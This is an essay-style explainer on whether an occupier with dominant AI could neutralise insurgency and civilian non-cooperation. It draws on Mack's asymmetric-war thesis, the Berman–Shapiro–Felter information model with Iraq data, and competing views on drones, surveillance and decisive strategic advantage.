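# Insurgency and popular resistance against an occupier with dominant AI

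## How guerrilla resistance made occupation costly

An insurgency is a long armed struggle by a weaker organisation that hides among civilians and avoids open battle. In the decades after the Second World War, insurgents wore down several industrial powers with far stronger armies. France gave up Indochina in 1954 and Algeria in 1962. American troops left Vietnam in 1973, and Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. The United States took only weeks to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, but spent years fighting the guerrillas who came afterwards. The guerrillas in Afghanistan, the Taliban, retook the capital in August 2021.

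Because of this record, a population that has lost the conventional war still has some leverage over the winner, since it can make an occupier that stays keep losing soldiers and money. Progress in artificial intelligence has put that leverage in doubt. An occupier whose machines could watch everyone, pick out the fighters and patrol the streets might avoid much of what France, the Soviet Union and the United States lost. A state with a large enough lead in AI could then hope to control other peoples with losses it found acceptable. Whether that is realistic depends first on what made the losses so heavy in earlier occupations.

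### Terms

Popular resistance is broader than insurgency and covers all opposition to an occupier by the population, armed or not, including strikes and sabotage. Its unarmed part, non-cooperation, is the withholding of labour, taxes, information or obedience. Unarmed movements are at least as common as armed ones. Of the 628 campaigns that the political scientist Erica Chenoweth counted in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, 325 relied overwhelmingly on civil resistance and 303 involved organised armed force.

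Counterinsurgency is what a government or occupier does to defeat an insurgency, whether by force, services, policing or politics. Metz (2024) argues in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* that insurgency is best understood as a strategy that desperate organisations adopt when neither politics nor conventional war can get them what they want. They try to shift the contest to politics and psychology, where they have a chance, and much of their violence is meant to send a message to an audience.

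Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied when it comes under the actual authority of a hostile army. Some of the wars in this history fit that definition only loosely. In South Vietnam, and for most of their time in Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces fought beside a local government they had helped create or keep in power. Like an occupier, they still had to control a population that partly supported the other side, and much of the research treats foreign troops and their local allies together as "the government".

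An AI-dominant occupier would be a power whose lead in AI is so large that rivals cannot match its surveillance, weapons or machine labour. No such power exists. At the end of 2026 the leading American developers are months ahead of their Chinese competitors, which gives a rival time to field something similar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into discussions of AI. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and it remains hypothetical. Evidence from present-day wars and police states concerns governments whose AI is good but not dominant, so applying it to a dominant power means extrapolating.

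### The four costs

Holding a hostile country places four demands on an occupier, and AI might affect each differently. The occupier has to find the fighters. It has to supply soldiers and accept that some of them will die. It needs some cooperation from the population, and its own government has to remain willing to sustain the occupation.

Soldiers in a guerrilla war often cannot tell fighters from the civilians they live among, which scholars call the identification problem. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) examines wars in which small mobile groups strike and withdraw while courting at least part of the population. In such wars, an army that cannot tell fighters from civilians may punish the wrong people and so feed the insurgency. Firepower did little to solve this problem in Iraq. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter 2008) counts 168,730 recorded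 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces between February 2004 and December 2008, excluding attacks that clearly targeted civilians or other insurgents. American troops could have stopped almost any of these attacks had they known of it beforehand, but they lacked the names and places that neighbours often knew. At a council meeting in the town of Tal Afar in 2006, a Shia sheikh told his Sunni colleagues, "Some of you know who they are."

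Guerrillas also tie down large numbers of troops. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) describes a dilemma that Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap both stressed. An occupier that spreads its troops out to control territory leaves them thin enough to attack, but if it concentrates them for safety, other areas go unguarded. The only way out is to send more troops. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there and was losing. In Algeria its force grew to 400,000.

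American forces in Vietnam peaked at about 500,000, and the US National Archives lists 58,220 American military deaths. The Congressional Research Service later put the war's cost at about $738 billion in 2011 prices. In Iraq, American forces peaked at roughly 170,000, and about 4,400 American service members died between 2003 and 2010, by the Pentagon's count. By the end of 2008, at least 100,000 civilians had died there, as Berman and colleagues report, and the war and rebuilding had cost hundreds of billions of dollars. American forces in Afghanistan peaked at roughly 100,000. The US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported in 2021 that the United States had spent $837 billion on fighting and $145 billion on rebuilding, and that 2,443 American and at least 66,000 Afghan government troops had died.

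Third, an occupier had to win civilians' cooperation. For years the people of Anbar, a largely Sunni province west of Baghdad, knew who the insurgents were but lacked the will or the means to resist them. In late spring 2006 a number of local leaders decided to share what they knew with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose for two months, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. In general, it is harder to tell whether such cooperation weakens an insurgency or follows from its weakening. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies by the American research organisation RAND, concluded that civilians' willingness to report on insurgents usually results from the success of the government's security measures. Their information then helps to defeat the insurgents faster.

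Occupiers have tried to buy this help with aid. American officials ran a rural development programme in Vietnam partly because villagers whose basic needs it met gave better intelligence on the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south. In a 2010 survey, 61% of 210 officers and officials who handled American money for local projects in Afghanistan said they would halt a project if the local population gave more support to the insurgents.

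Political will, the last of the four, ran out in Vietnam while the American army could still fight. In the Tet offensive of 1968, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam and suffered a heavy defeat by the American measure of enemy dead. But the offensive affected American politics so strongly that President Johnson decided not to run for another term, and Washington refused the military's request for more troops for the first time, turning down 200,000. American troops left Afghanistan in 2021 under an agreement the United States had signed with the Taliban the year before, although the Taliban had never been able to defeat them in open battle.

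### Mack's argument: who is fighting for survival

Mack sought to explain how a weak side can win a war when it cannot defeat the strong side's army. He began with the fact that insurgents cannot invade the external power's homeland. Even if they destroyed its whole force in the field, the power could raise and send another, so they can win only if it loses its political ability to continue the war. Politics also limits how large a force it sends. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, the American force in Vietnam was roughly a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

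The war is total for the people under occupation, because their survival as a political community is at stake, but limited for the occupier. Occupation tends to unite the occupied groups against a common enemy and make them willing to accept heavy losses. Nothing comparable unites the occupier's public. People accept conscription and higher taxes when they are fighting for survival. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* argues that a limited war takes no automatic priority over other social, political and economic aims, and everyone who loses money or sons to it can ask why they should bear the loss.

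Insurgent attacks matter mainly for their effect on the occupier's domestic politics. Mack separates direct costs (dead soldiers, destroyed equipment) from indirect ones, which are psychological and political, and argues that direct costs gain strategic importance only when they lead to indirect ones. The dispute over the war is itself a cost, because it crowds out the government's other goals. Soldiers are less willing to risk their lives, and Mack points to the mutinies, desertions and murders of officers in the last American years in Vietnam. The public is also quicker to condemn cruelty. The British public raised no great outcry over the fire-bombing of Dresden while Britain was fighting for its life, whereas the use of napalm in Vietnam provoked wide protest. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." If the insurgents survive and keep imposing costs,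 political support in the occupier's country shifts towards those who want to leave.

At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese destroyed a French garrison that made up only 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but the loss was enough to end the French government's capacity to continue the war. In Algiers, General Massu's troops broke the urban organisation of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, which never regained the military initiative. But the torture they used helped to turn opinion in France against the war, and within four years France had given up.

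Mack acknowledged cases that fit his argument badly. Soviet troops quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow believed its own security was at stake in both countries, and it did not permit the kind of domestic opposition that Washington and Paris faced. A settler population that breaks with the mother country, as white Rhodesians had done, is also an exception. It is fighting for its own survival and has nowhere to withdraw to, so the asymmetry in stakes disappears. Censorship can also limit opposition at home. Mack observed that American bombing in Laos drew far less protest than the war in neighboring Vietnam because the press could not enter the battle zones. He still expected a long limited war to divide a closed regime, at least within its elite, and took Portugal's African wars as his example. Before the article appeared, officers in Lisbon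 had overthrown the dictatorship, and the new government dropped its insistence on keeping the colonies.

A more general objection to Mack's thesis comes from the 89 insurgencies that RAND examined. The median insurgency lasted ten years, and the government was more likely to win the longer one went on, though the statistical link was weak. This is evidence against a loose version of the thesis, in which insurgents win simply by surviving, but less against the thesis itself. The RAND cases include governments fighting on their own soil, such as those of Colombia, Sri Lanka and Peru, and the war was no more "limited" for them than for the rebels. Lyall and Wilson found that the stronger side was more likely to lose when it was a foreign occupier, as Mack would predict.

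Automation also threatens his argument more directly than the others. The occupiers he studied used up conscripts, tax money and public attention. An occupier that lost machines instead of soldiers would still be fighting a limited war, but fewer people at home would have a reason to object.

### A model of what civilians know

Mack assumed that the insurgents would survive on the ground but did not explain how. Berman, Shapiro and Felter address that question with a model that has three players: a rebel group, a government (with any allied foreign forces) and a community of civilians. The game has four steps.

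1. Chance fixes the community's attitude, *n*, which measures how much it dislikes being under government control. Only the community knows the exact value. The others know the range in which it lies, and that every value in the range is equally likely.
2. The government chooses how much to spend on local services, *g*, and how much military effort to make, *m*. At the same moment the rebels choose how much violence, *v*, to attempt against the government.
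3. The community observes these choices and decides how much information, *i*, to share with the government, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
4. Either the government or the rebels turn out to control the area, and each player receives its payoff.

Civilians move last because a tip needs no preparation, while troops, building projects and ambushes do. The probability that the government controls the area is

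P = h(m) × i

where h(m) is the effectiveness of the military effort. It starts at 0 when there is no effort and climbs towards 1, with each further unit of effort adding less than the one before. "Control" has a narrow meaning here. In an area that the government controls, attacks on its forces fail. In an area under rebel control its troops may still be present, but the attacks on them do damage.

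Because the two terms are multiplied, neither can replace the other. If military effectiveness is already high, at 0.9, and civilians share little, at 0.1, the government controls the area with a probability of 9%. The table shows what happens when the government improves either term.

| | i = 0.1 | i = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9 | 9% | 54% |
| h = 0.99 | 9.9% | 59.4% |

Making force nearly perfect adds less than one percentage point to the probability while the population stays silent. More information raises the probability sixfold with the original force. Because h can never exceed 1, P can never exceed i, so when i is 0.1, P cannot exceed 10% however large the army is. The lower row also shows that better weapons help more once people talk, since the same military improvement adds 5.4 points when i is 0.6.

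If the government wins control, the community gains the services *g* but has to live under rule it dislikes, which it counts as a loss of *n*. If the rebels win, it gets no services and suffers from the violence *v*, for instance through crossfire. The community therefore prefers to inform when g − n > −v, which simplifies to n < g + v. It shares everything if this condition holds and nothing otherwise. An intermediate value such as 0.6 is best read as an expectation, formed before anyone but the community knows *n*. For example, if *n* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and *g* and *v* add up to 6, the community has a 60% chance of informing.

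The condition also gives rebels a reason to restrain themselves, because their violence leads civilians to inform on them. Even a government that cares nothing for civilians will provide services to get information from them. The paper says such a government may closely resemble an occupying power.

The result assumes that informants are anonymous and, in the basic version, that the rebels do not take revenge on the community. When Berman and colleagues add retaliation, civilians become less likely to share information. The result also assumes that the government is strong enough to act on what it learns. Berman and Matanock (2015), in *The Empiricists' Insurgency*, restrict the theory to such lopsided wars because knowing where an enemy commander is has little value if he is in a bunker the government can't reach.

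For an AI-dominant occupier, the model's most important assumption is that information comes from civilians, who can refuse to give it. The formula has no term for what a government might learn from cameras, phone records or drones. If machines could supply what the neighbours know, civilians' silence would no longer limit the government's control, and the population would lose much of its power to protect the fighters. That limit would stay the same if machines mostly improved h, by making raids faster and strikes more accurate.

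### The test in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts in ten half-year periods from 2004 to 2008 and published the final version of their paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2011. They compared the number of attacks per resident with spending on small local projects, most of it from a fund that American commanders could use at their discretion. The spending totaled about $3.1 billion across nearly 30,000 projects.

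Districts that received more money had more attacks. The model predicts that this can happen, because a government trying to suppress violence will spend most where it expects the most violence. Comparing changes within each district from one half-year to the next removes the effect of lasting differences between districts. In that comparison, more spending went with fewer attacks, and the result held after allowing for trends already under way.

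The study found no effect before 2007. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar spent per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people per half-year, against an average of 58.6 over the whole period. At that rate, the study estimated, about $37 per resident would offset the average level of violence. But average spending was under $11 per resident, so the estimate assumes that the effect continues unchanged far beyond what commanders usually spent.

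In early 2007, American troops began moving out of large bases into small posts among the population, patrolling more on foot and dealing more with local leaders. The authors think this taught the troops what each community wanted. Projects under $50,000, which commanders could approve with less outside authorisation, reduced violence several times as much per dollar as larger ones. About 90% of American reconstruction spending had no such effect.

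The increase in US troops in 2007 seems unlikely to explain the result. Most of the reinforcements went to Baghdad and its surroundings, and the result was essentially the same when the nine Baghdad districts were left out. Nor does it seem that the projects reduced violence by giving work to young men who might otherwise have fought, because districts with higher unemployment had less violence.

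The study does not measure tips. It links spending to attacks and infers that information was the connection. Nobody assigned the money at random, and units differed in what they reported as an attack. The paper concedes that services could have reduced violence in other ways, for example if civilians actively resisted the rebels or if the money won over their leaders. The Iraq results are good evidence that local civilians affected the level of violence and responded to how the occupier treated them, but weaker evidence that information explains the link between spending and violence.

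### How often insurgents win

Guerrillas win less often than Vietnam and Afghanistan suggest. Metz writes that most insurgencies never take root, grow strong or reach their goals, and thinks that a "myth of the guerrilla" has led many people to overrate their chances and take up arms. *A Contrarian View*, by the military historian Donald Stoker, cites a database of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War, of which the insurgents won 41%. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that since 2010 only 8% of violent revolutions have succeeded, compared with just under 34% of nonviolent ones.

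Databases tend to leave out groups that the police broke up in their first months, so the true failure rate is probably higher than these figures. But an insurgency that falls short of victory may still win concessions. Lyall and Wilson count such draws as failures for the government, and by that measure governments' success rate has fallen sharply since the nineteenth century. RAND found that even militarily weak insurgencies won half of the cases that had a clear winner.

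Outside help made a larger difference. In conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents backed by a foreign state won two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. RAND warns against treating this correlation as a cause, but it was among the study's most robust results. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing throughout the American war, and the Afghans who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s had American backing. A power with a decisive strategic advantage could probably frighten off most such sponsors. The insurgents' chances would then be poor even if the occupier's machines were no better than people at finding them.

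## Four answers to whether AI would end that leverage

Writers on AI and war give four broad answers to whether a defeated population would keep its leverage. Some expect machines to end it. Others think occupation would stay difficult because its main problems are political. A third group expects cheap AI and drones to strengthen the weaker side. A fourth thinks the question matters little, because a dominant power could get what it wanted without occupying anyone. Few of these writers had an AI-dominant occupier in mind. Several were writing about a government and its own citizens, and others about wars between states, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to foreign rule.

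### Machines would end it

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, made an early version of this argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*, an essay that the news site Quartz published more than a decade ago. In 1400, Smith writes, the battlefield was ruled by horse archers, noblemen who had trained all their lives. Then guns made it possible for a farmer with two weeks' training to kill one. For centuries afterwards, military success depended on persuading large numbers of ordinary people to fight. Bombers and tanks can destroy infantry, but they cost so much that masses of cheaply armed men still deter industrial countries from long wars. Smith notes that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq cost the United States much more than they cost its opponents.

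Smith calls this "People Power" and acknowledges that it did not always serve freedom, since Stalin and Mao used it too. But even they had to win hearts and minds to hold power, and their regimes softened once people turned against them. Once autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale, a ruler would no longer need the loyalty of large numbers of people, and a tyranny could survive any shift in opinion. Smith expects this change to be permanent. Governments that live off natural resources, such as Saudi Arabia's, already spend heavily to keep their people from rebelling, and Smith asks what those countries will look like as repression gets cheaper.

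In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith declared that the fighting in Ukraine had vindicated the earlier prediction about drones. Smith expects the trend to continue because machines are getting cheaper and soldiers more expensive. A soldier's cost rises with what people can earn elsewhere and with the value their society puts on a life. The war in Ukraine supports Smith's prediction about battlefields, but it provides much less evidence about whether a government can rule a hostile city with drones. Smith acknowledges in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026) that armies still cannot hold territory without humans.

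An occupier with cheap weapons still needs to know whom to use them on. Chris Meserole, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, addressed that problem in *Wars of None* (2018), a review of two books on technology and war. One was *Small Wars, Big Data*, in which Berman, Felter and Shapiro develop their theory that insurgencies are contests over what civilians know. Meserole describes how a government might respond to that theory. A "hearts-and-minds" approach coaxes information out of civilians, and a "brute force" approach coerces it out of them. A "big brother" approach would bypass them, because a state with enough sensors, cameras and processing power to track everyone has little need of informants. Civilians' silence, which limits the government in Berman and colleagues' model, would not limit such a state. The state might not even need to fight much, which is why Meserole calls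 this future "wars of none".

Meserole's conclusion depends on AI favouring scale and centralisation, and on the government having access to the products and infrastructure of a great power. An AI-dominant occupier would meet those conditions by definition. But the evidence available to Meserole was weaker than his conclusion. Research on Iraq had found that mobile phones reduced insurgent violence, apparently because people could inform easily and anonymously. The phones made cooperation safer, but for his conclusion to hold, cameras would have to make it unnecessary.

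Vaniver (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, gives a more recent version in a short April post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*. Vaniver suggests that popular government has depended on states needing masses of willing soldiers and taxpayers, and that this need may be ending. States may be able to produce weapons whether or not they are popular, use robots to carry out orders human soldiers would refuse, and identify and destroy dissenters using few resources. Control over automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes from a large workforce.

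Most of the post concerns governments and their citizens, but a footnote deals with empires. Empires used to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled, so that resentment would make the police willing to be brutal. Autonomous weapons would supply such enforcers in any number, and they would be hard to bribe. Vaniver allows one exception, which is that individual hackers and saboteurs may still be able to disrupt large systems even if mass protest becomes easy to ignore. This exception matters a good deal to an occupied people, because sabotage has long been part of popular resistance.

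Human security forces restrain a government in two ways. It cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, which is one reason some researchers worry about AI-enabled coups. A foreign occupier is restrained both by its own soldiers, whose families at home vote or at least complain, and by the local police it recruits, whose families are among the people they are supposed to control. Machines would reduce its need for both groups.

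The effect on the home public matters most for Mack's theory. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) compares autonomous forces with the mass musket armies that replaced knights. Those armies needed public support because so many people had to serve in them. Autonomous forces isolate the population from a war's casualties, which weakens the tie between a democracy and the wars it fights.

Put together as an argument about occupation, the case runs as follows.

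1. Insurgents survive because the occupier cannot tell them from civilians and the civilians will not say.
2. Cheap sensors and AI would identify the fighters without civilians' help.
3. Machines could do the patrolling, guarding and killing at a price the occupier could pay indefinitely.
4. Machines do not refuse orders or change sides, and few people at home would mourn their loss.
5. Automated industry would supply the occupier's income, so it would not need the population's labour or taxes.

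If all of this holds, the population can neither hide its fighters nor make the occupier suffer, and it has nothing left to withhold. The first premise describes the past, but the other four are forecasts. If each had a 70% chance of coming true and they were independent, the probability of all four coming true would be 24%. They are not independent, since the same progress would probably make machines better at recognising people, patrolling streets and running factories, so anyone who accepts the 70% figures should put the joint probability above 24%. If only some of the forecasts came true, the occupier's machines might find most fighters while it still relied on local workers. It would then face fewer ambushes but just as many strikes.

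Barbara F. Walter, a scholar of civil wars, accepts much of this reasoning for a government facing its own citizens. In *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, Walter (2026) writes that governments fighting mass rebellions have long had trouble finding the rebels and finding people willing to kill fellow citizens. AI combined with existing surveillance could do much to solve the first problem. Even weapons that were not yet fully autonomous would ease the second, because a few people could authorise attacks while machines did everything else. Walter suspects that many survivors would give up against such odds.

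Yet Walter expects the same technology to make societies harder to conquer from outside. A foreign invader, unlike a domestic government, does not already control the communications networks and databases. Citizens may also decide that living under a home-grown dictatorship is better than dying, whereas Ukrainians fought on because they would probably have lost their country if defeated. A power that had already conquered a country would fall between these cases. It could take over the networks and records, or build its own, and so gain most of the advantages of a domestic government. But the people would still be under foreign rule, which Walter and Mack both consider a strong motive to resist.

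### The obstacle is political

Artificial general intelligence is usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, grants that it would bring real military advantages. Drone swarms might overwhelm local defences, and constant monitoring might leave an enemy nowhere to hide on the battlefield. Weisiger expects capable opponents to find countermeasures, as both sides have in Ukraine, but then supposes that one country wins a decisive conventional victory anyway. The United States won such victories in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the form of government it wanted, for reasons other than a shortage of military capacity.

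An occupier with superior AI might hope to persuade people instead. Weisiger doubts that any message could get soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People would also know that their occupier had powerful AI. If they took every opinion that suited the occupier for AI-generated propaganda, nationalist resistance would probably harden and the country would become more difficult to govern. Local politicians who sincerely favoured cooperation might then have trouble getting people to listen.

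The suspicion could also damage the resistance. Weisiger notes that AI propaganda can make people sceptical even of genuine messages, and an underground movement needs its supporters to trust what it tells them. An occupier might therefore accept being disbelieved if people stopped believing the resistance too.

If military capacity includes knowing who the insurgents are, the United States did lack it in Iraq, and AI might supply it. Weisiger's argument is stronger about aims. The United States wanted governments in Kabul and Baghdad that their own citizens would serve in, obey and defend. Better surveillance would have helped those governments find their enemies, but it would not have given citizens a reason to risk their lives for the government.

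A commenter on Vaniver's post took the political argument further, writing that strong states can already win the conventional war, so it is the difficulty of the occupation afterwards that protects weak ones. The hard part of an occupation is convincing the conquered that the government is legitimate. An occupier that fails at this can draw almost no power from a modern economy, so it has little reason to stay, and knowing who its opponents are does not make killing them profitable.

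Someone defending the post replied that this assumes the occupier needs the population. As robots replace workers, states will care more about raw materials and less about whether people accept their rule. An occupier would then need only enough robots to secure the mines, whose output would go into more robots and goods. The first commenter answered that no practical number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population without mass killing or displacement, because insurgents could keep denying access to most of an area's resources. A state that wanted the minerals but was unwilling to kill or displace people on that scale should bargain for them, which would look like trade.

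A third participant then said that the two seemed to agree about how occupation works but draw opposite conclusions. Both thought that an occupier willing to kill or expel the inhabitants could take the resources. They disagreed about whether it would do so, and the participant called this willingness the "crux parameter".

Nobody in the exchange under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* estimates how many robots a mine would need. A mine is small, so an occupier could fence and watch it far more easily than a city, but the roads, power lines and port it depends on are harder to protect. Whether the mine's output would pay for guarding all of them depends on prices and engineering, and the answer could differ between a gold mine on the coast and a copper mine a thousand kilometres inland.

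Legitimacy is probably also a higher standard than the political argument needs. People have worked for occupiers they hated because they needed wages or thought resistance was hopeless. The argument requires only that an occupier needs some work and obedience from the population, and that force is a poor way to get them. This version does not depend on what people believe about their rulers, and it fails only if the occupier can do without the population's work or if fear is enough to make people comply.

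### Cheap AI would arm the weaker side

Besides "wars of none", Meserole described a second possible future in which AI and autonomous weapons become cheap, widely sold commodities. Many advanced AI projects were already open source when he wrote, and Islamic State had flown off-the-shelf drones in Iraq and Syria. Insurgents might get weapons nearly as good as a government's for a fraction of the cost. Meserole thought the balance could then shift slightly in their favour.

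The specialists T.X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps go further and argue that autonomous weapons will tend to favour weaker or poorer forces, including insurgents. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, an April 2024 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, examines their view. Part of their case is that a weapon that has to recognise its own target is more useful against a state, which has public buildings, officials and large military vehicles, than against insurgents, who look like everyone else. Insurgents may also accept error rates that a liberal democracy would not, and a large number of cheap weapons can overwhelm a small number of expensive ones.

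In the essay on drone militaries, Smith quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, who puts the price of a small attack drone at about $400, an artillery shell at about $4,000 and a tank at perhaps $5 million. Drones this cheap are within reach of people who could never afford a tank, much as cheap rifles once were. Smith had once argued that cheap drones would instead end People Power, because rulers could buy them rather than hire soldiers. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if the decisive military unit is a young engineer with a drone, states will have to please a large class of such people, but if it is an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model, a few hundred people at the top will matter and the rest will live under surveillance.

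The Georgetown article explains that a technology both sides can buy may narrow the richer side's lead if it has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. For illustration, if the military value of a drone fleet grew with the square root of its size, an occupier with 10,000 drones would get only ten times the value that insurgents got from 100. If value grew in direct proportion to size, the occupier would get a hundred times as much. Nobody knows how value actually grows with fleet size, and the article leaves open whether 20 autonomous drones are even ten times as useful in a firefight as one.

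Insurgents would not have to match the occupier, since in Mack's account they need only survive and keep inflicting losses. Cheap drones could make those attacks less expensive. But an occupier that had replaced most of its soldiers would lose mainly cheap machines. To have a political effect, the attacks would have to threaten people or property that the occupier's public cared about. The argument that the weak will be better armed therefore depends on how many people the occupier still has to send.

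Georgetown Security Studies Review lists reasons why the advantage might go to regular forces instead, but makes no forecast. Errors matter less in surveillance than in killing, so drones may be useful for watching people before they are reliable as weapons. Surveillance would probably help regular forces more than insurgents, partly because it may need large facilities for storing and analysing data. Insurgents may also find it hard to smuggle or make components in quantity, and the best AI models for combat may need training data that is not public.

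Countermeasures could matter most. In the late nineteenth century, a French school of naval thought, the *Jeune École*, held that small, cheap torpedo boats would make the big ships of powers like Britain too vulnerable. Navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and a new class of warship, the destroyer, and the big ships survived in most settings. If the only good defence against drone swarms is large, conspicuous equipment such as vehicle-mounted lasers, an occupier could field it but insurgents generally could not. If no defence works well, the occupier might have to keep its troops out of sight and continue the occupation with its own drones.

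The argument is also weak on production. Azhnyuk says that Ukraine, a state with an industrial base and foreign backing, made 4 million small attack drones in a year and that China could make 4 billion. Smith suggests that future wars may go to whichever economy builds more drones. An underground movement would come last in such a contest, and an AI-dominant occupier with automated factories might have a larger lead over it than any army has ever had over an insurgency. Walter expects citizens to gain first, because they improvise quickly, and governments to then learn and build on a scale that nobody else can match.

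Meserole thought both futures could occur, in different places. His best guess was that AI would strengthen insurgencies in weak or failing states and leave them less room to operate elsewhere. An AI-dominant power would be strong, but the local government through which it tried to rule might be weak.

### A dominant power need not occupy

Guerrillas can hurt only an occupier within their reach. Some writers therefore think that whether guerrilla resistance survives would matter little to a hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage.

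Bostrom tied that term to the creation of a "singleton", a single decision-making agency with lasting authority over the whole world. The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds this too vague and proposes a narrower test that does not mention governing anybody. An actor has the advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while its own development continues. Over time, such an actor would dominate the world.

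Pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a hidden drone swarm. A state may never need to use a capability it can reveal, because the threat alone can make rivals back down. If countries agreed by treaty to develop advanced AI only in a joint project, and punished anyone who broke the rule, the project's leaders could hold the advantage without fighting.

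Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* reached a similar conclusion from recent wars. One objected that the political argument relied too heavily on the occupations of the 2000s and 2010s. In newer wars, this commenter held, the attacker often wants to leave the other country unable to maintain air defences or rebuild a serious army. The attacker can then use missiles and bombers to stop that country from ever rearming. In the commenter's example of a Chinese war against the United States, China would want to destroy the machines and kill the experts behind the American carrier fleet. It could then leave the rest of the country alone, and would have no wish to station peacekeepers in Indiana while people with rifles shot at them for decades.

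Someone who reasons this way can accept everything Weisiger says about Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars went badly because Washington tried to remake two societies, and a hegemon that wanted only to prevent rivals from arming could avoid attempting that. Factories, shipyards and large data centres are also much easier to find than guerrillas. Occupied people would still have leverage in principle, but such a hegemon would occupy hardly anyone.

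The commenter who had defended the importance of legitimacy replied that such wars can stop a state from projecting power abroad but cannot produce political change inside it. Taking and keeping territory still means fighting as an occupier. So the argument holds only for a hegemon with limited aims, and those aims might grow. Disarmament also has to last. If a dangerous AI project could run in a small building, a power that wanted to be sure its rivals stayed disarmed would need inspectors, informants or very good surveillance inside their countries, and would then depend to some extent on people there. If such projects always needed huge amounts of chips and electricity, it could monitor them from a distance.

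The hegemon would also have to be able to carry out its threats. Weisiger considers it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear power by force, since a single surviving missile could destroy one of their cities. Pimpale agrees that an advantage is not decisive as long as the victim can retaliate meaningfully. But most peoples have no nuclear weapons, and the threat to them could be real long before anyone had a decisive advantage over the great powers.

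Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to use it, but Pimpale counts a capability only if its owner might plausibly use it, even in retaliation. In the early Cold War, some senior American officers wanted to exploit the United States' lead in nuclear weapons with a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths it would have caused.

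### The points in dispute

Five questions separate these views.

- Identification: can machines tell fighters from the civilians around them without those civilians' help, and accurately enough to act on?
- Manpower: can machines do the work that once tied down hundreds of thousands of soldiers, including work at close quarters such as searching houses?
- Spread of technology: would the resistance have AI and drones good enough to hurt the occupier, even if its systems were years behind?
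- Cooperation and territory: does the occupier want anything that it can get only from a working population or from holding the land?
- Restraint: how many people is the occupier willing to kill or expel, and what stops it from going further?

The table gives the answer that each view needs. "Either" means that the view could survive both answers.

| | Machines end the leverage | The obstacle is political | Cheap AI arms the weak | No need to occupy |
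|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can machines find the fighters? | Yes | Either | Not reliably | Either |
| Can machines replace soldiers? | Yes | Either, if people must still run the country | Not fully | Only for strikes and monitoring |
| Does the technology spread to resisters? | No, or too slowly to matter | Either | Yes | Not to rival states |
| Does the occupier need cooperation or territory? | Territory perhaps, cooperation no | Cooperation, yes | Territory, yes | Neither |
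| Is the occupier restrained? | Either | Yes | Yes, at least partly | Enough will to make threats credible |

Some of these views are compatible. Governing a foreign people might remain as hard as Weisiger thinks even if it became easy to forbid them certain weapons. Those people would then keep control of their daily lives but lose any say over the balance of power. The claims that AI exposes insurgents and that AI arms them are harder to reconcile, but both could be true if, as Meserole expects, the result varies with the strength of the state.

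Restraint affects almost every other row. An occupier willing to destroy whole communities doesn't need to identify anyone, so poor surveillance protects a population only from an occupier unwilling to do that. Good surveillance could let an occupier use selective violence, targeting people for what they did, where earlier armies shelled the village. Fewer people would die, and those who stayed out of the struggle would have less reason to join it. Accurate surveillance might therefore help an occupier with scruples more than a ruthless one, which could empty the village without it.

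## Whether machines can find fighters among civilians

Meserole and Vaniver expect machines to identify fighters for an occupier without help from civilians. These machines would have to search a population made up almost entirely of civilians and be right often enough for the occupier to act on the results.

### Adding sensors to the model

Berman and colleagues write the probability that the government controls an area as P = h × i, where *h* is the effectiveness of its force and *i* is the information civilians share. Sensors can enter the formula as a second source. Let *s* be the probability that cameras, phone records and drones would reveal the fighters if no civilian said a word, and read *i* as the probability that civilians would reveal them. (The sensor term is an illustration and does not appear in the published model.) The occupier stays ignorant only if both sources fail, which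 happens with a probability of (1 − i)(1 − s). Its total information is one minus that, so

P = h × [1 − (1 − i)(1 − s)]

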